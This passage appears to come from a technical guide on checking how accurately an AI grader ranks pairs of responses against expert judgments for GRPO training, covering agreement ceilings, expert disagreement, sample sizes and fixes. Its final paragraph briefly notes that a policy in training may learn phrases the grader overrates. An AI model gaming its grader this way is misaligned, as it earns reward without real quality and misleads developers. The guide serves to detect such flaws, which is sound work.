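If two experts agree on 66% of close pairs, the probability $p$ that one expert is right is 0.78, so a perfect grader would match one expert only 78% of the time. It would match the majority of several experts more often, because the majority is right more often.

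| Experts per pair | Highest possible match with their majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 7 | 96% |

Using three experts costs less than three times as much as using one, because the third is needed only when the first two disagree. That happens on 34% of pairs, so each pair needs 2.34 judgments on average.

The same model converts a grader's match with experts into an estimate of its true accuracy. If the grader matches a single expert on a share $m$ of pairs, its accuracy is

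$$g = \frac{m-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

If an expert is right 78% of the time ($p = 0.78$), a grader that matches one expert 70% of the time is right about 85% of the time, and a grader that matches 66% of the time is as accurate as an expert.

The agreement rate in this formula has to be between two individual experts. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers matched the majority view of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. Using that figure would overstate the ceiling, because an expert usually agrees with a majority more often than with any one colleague.

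The ceiling also depends on how difficulty varies across pairs. Suppose that every expert sees the right order on 32% of pairs, and the other 68% are coin flips. Two experts would still agree 66% of the time, but even a perfect grader would match one expert only 66% of the time, and adding experts wouldn't raise that figure. The ceiling for matching one expert therefore lies between 66% and 78%. Having five experts each judge a subset of pairs can narrow that range. All five would agree on 29% of pairs if every pair were equally hard, and on 36% in the coin-flip case.

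These figures also affect measured accuracy by quality gap. If three experts judge equally hard pairs, their majority is right on 98% of the pairs where they are unanimous but only 78% of those where they split. A perfect grader scored against the majority would therefore appear 20 points less accurate on the split pairs, so only a larger drop is evidence that the grader does worse on close pairs.

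A developer can also measure how well the experts themselves perform without modelling their errors. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses. The study compared each rater with the average of the other two, and then compared the model judge with the same average. The judge's Spearman correlation with that average was 0.831 and the raters' was 0.822. The judge did slightly worse on Krippendorff's alpha (0.786 against 0.807), which also drops when scores are too high or too low overall. The rank correlation is more relevant because GRPO would remove an error shared by every response in a group. But these responses came from 11 models and covered a wide range of scores, which makes them much easier to rank than one policy's rollouts.

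### Hard pairs and real disagreement

The ceiling calculation assumes that there is one true order, which experts sometimes get wrong. If experts instead apply different standards, adding more of them only shows which standard is more common.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one forced choice from each anonymous expert can't reveal why experts disagree. A 50–50 split could come from experts who all choose at random, two camps with stable, opposing preferences, or experts who all consider the responses equal. Letting experts choose a tie identifies the third case, and asking the same experts again separates the first two. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be how often two different experts disagree about a pair and $D_{\text{same}}$ how often one expert disagrees with their own earlier answer. Then $D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}}$ is the part of the disagreement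 that comes from lasting differences between experts.

Suppose different experts disagree on 34% of pairs. If each expert also reverses 34% of their own choices when judging the same pairs again, the disagreement is all noise, and more experts will help. If experts reverse only 10%, lasting differences between them account for 24 of the 34 points, and the developer has to decide whose standard the policy should learn.

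Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, with 512 single answers and up to 64 repeats for every pair, more than any developer can collect from experts. But the identity also holds for averages, so a developer can compare the two rates over all the repeated pairs together. The repeats should come days later, because experts who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, which exaggerates the lasting differences.

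The experts as a group can also disagree with the grader, perhaps because the pairs are hard or because the experts apply a standard the grader lacks. Okabe and colleagues developed a test for this with ten experts, who each judged the same 200 pairs of diagrams of materials' electronic structure. The experts' majority choice matched a numerical score on 83% of the pairs where both ranked one diagram higher.

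If two experts voted against the score on shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the pairs, independently, they would disagree with each other on a share

$$e_1(1-e_2)+e_2(1-e_1)$$

The experts disagreed less than predicted in 44 of the 45 possible pairings of experts. They may have shared a standard, or they may all have had trouble with the same hard pairs of responses. Recalculating the prediction within groups of pairs with similar score gaps controls for difficulty, and the experts still disagreed 7.5 percentage points less than predicted. In 400 simulations with hard pairs but no shared standard, the difference averaged 3.6 points and never reached 7.5. The count of 44 was weaker evidence of a shared standard, since 4% to 9% of simulations matched it.

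A developer can test the grader in place of the numerical score, but having ten experts judge every pair is expensive. It is cheaper to start by reading the pairs on which all the experts contradict the grader. With three experts, any two of whom agree 66% of the time, noise alone would make all three contradict a perfect grader on about 4 of 384 pairs if all pairs were equally hard. That number could be about 33 if the experts chose at random on most pairs. If there are clearly more than 33, the grader is probably wrong about something the experts agree on, and reading the pairs may show what it is.

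### How many pairs

The margin of error on a share is largest when the share is 50%. To estimate it within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

independent pairs. But pairs from one prompt aren't independent. If the grader badly overrates one of four responses, that error can affect three of the six pairs. The standard correction multiplies $n$ by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of pairs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's results on two pairs from the same prompt. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1, which a developer would have to check in a pilot.

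| Responses per prompt | Pairs per prompt | Prompts needed | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 384 | 384 |
| 4 | 6 | 96 | 576 |
| 8 | 28 | 51 | about 1,420 |

If two experts judge each of 576 pairs, and a third expert judges the pairs they disagree on, they would make about 1,350 judgments. At the lawyers' median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, that is 43 hours of work.

A fixed budget can go towards more pairs or more experts per pair. Suppose a grader is right 80% of the time and experts agree with each other 66% of the time. With 900 judgments, the developer can cover 900 independent pairs once or about 384 pairs with a majority vote. After correcting for expert errors, the margins of error are nearly equal, at 5.4 and 5.9 points respectively. The majority vote is safer because the correction is smaller and the result depends less on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard.

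To calculate the margin from the data, the developer resamples prompts instead of pairs. For each resample, the developer draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's pairs and judgments, and recalculates the accuracy. After about 2,000 resamples, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare two graders, the developer should use the same prompts for both in each resample, as *Whose Gold?* does with its two sources of labels.

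Comparing two graders can also take much less expert time than estimating the accuracy of either one. Pairs that both graders order the same way don't affect the difference in accuracy, so experts need to judge only the others. If two graders differ on 10% of pairs, the developer can score 3,840 pairs with both and send the 384 disputed ones to experts. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy is then about 1 percentage point, before correcting for expert errors and for pairs that share a prompt.

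### Acting on the results

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High pooled agreement, low pairwise accuracy | Errors fall on the criteria that separate responses, or the rubric has no such criteria | Rewrite or add criteria |
| Low pooled agreement, high pairwise accuracy | The grader is too strict or too lenient with whole groups | Use it for GRPO; recalibrate if scores must be comparable between prompts |
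| Many ties | Coarse criteria, or scores bunched at one end of the scale | Split criteria, use graded scores or compare responses jointly |
| Accurate on wide gaps only, order often flips | Random noise | Average repeated scores |
| Accurate on wide gaps only, order rarely flips | Bias, or a difference the grader can't see in one response alone | Compare responses jointly or change the grader |
| Errors correlate with length | Bias | Change the instructions or the grader; averaging won't help |
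| Experts can't separate the responses | No real difference, or conflicting standards | Drop such prompts, or choose a standard |

To check whether averaging is worth its cost, the developer compares the pairwise accuracy of single scores with that of the average of all the repeated scores. If the accuracy barely changes, most of the errors are bias, and more scores would only add expense.

To rewrite criteria, a developer needs to know which ones separate the policy's responses, and one group of responses isn't always enough to tell. Yazdani and colleagues split 48 rollouts for each prompt into groups of eight. On criteria that between 10% and 90% of rollouts met, two groups had different majority verdicts 26% to 32% of the time. A developer should therefore look at several groups for a prompt before removing a criterion that doesn't seem to separate responses.

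*CogEvol* (2026), a paper on generating learning environments, shows one way to fix bunched scores. Its researchers revised the judge's prompt based on how widely the scores spread over a held-out set of pages, then checked the revised judge against human ratings of 128 pages. The second check is needed because random noise would also spread the scores. After normalisation, the judge's average score was 0.54 and the human average was 0.25, which is harmless in GRPO if the judge overrates every response in a group by the same amount. The rated pages came from models of two sizes, so the judge could agree closely with the human ratings overall and still order responses to the same prompt poorly.

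The test covers only a sample of the training prompts, so the developer has to identify the kinds of prompt on which experts see no difference between the responses and remove all prompts of those kinds from training. Prompts on which experts consistently take opposite sides are different, because the policy will learn one side from whatever rubric the developer writes.

After any repair to the grader, the developer needs to test it again on new prompts, because a grader tuned on the first set will usually rank those responses more accurately than new ones. A further test should use responses from a short pilot training run. By then, the policy may have learned phrases that the grader overrates, and its responses may be closer in quality than the ones experts first judged.
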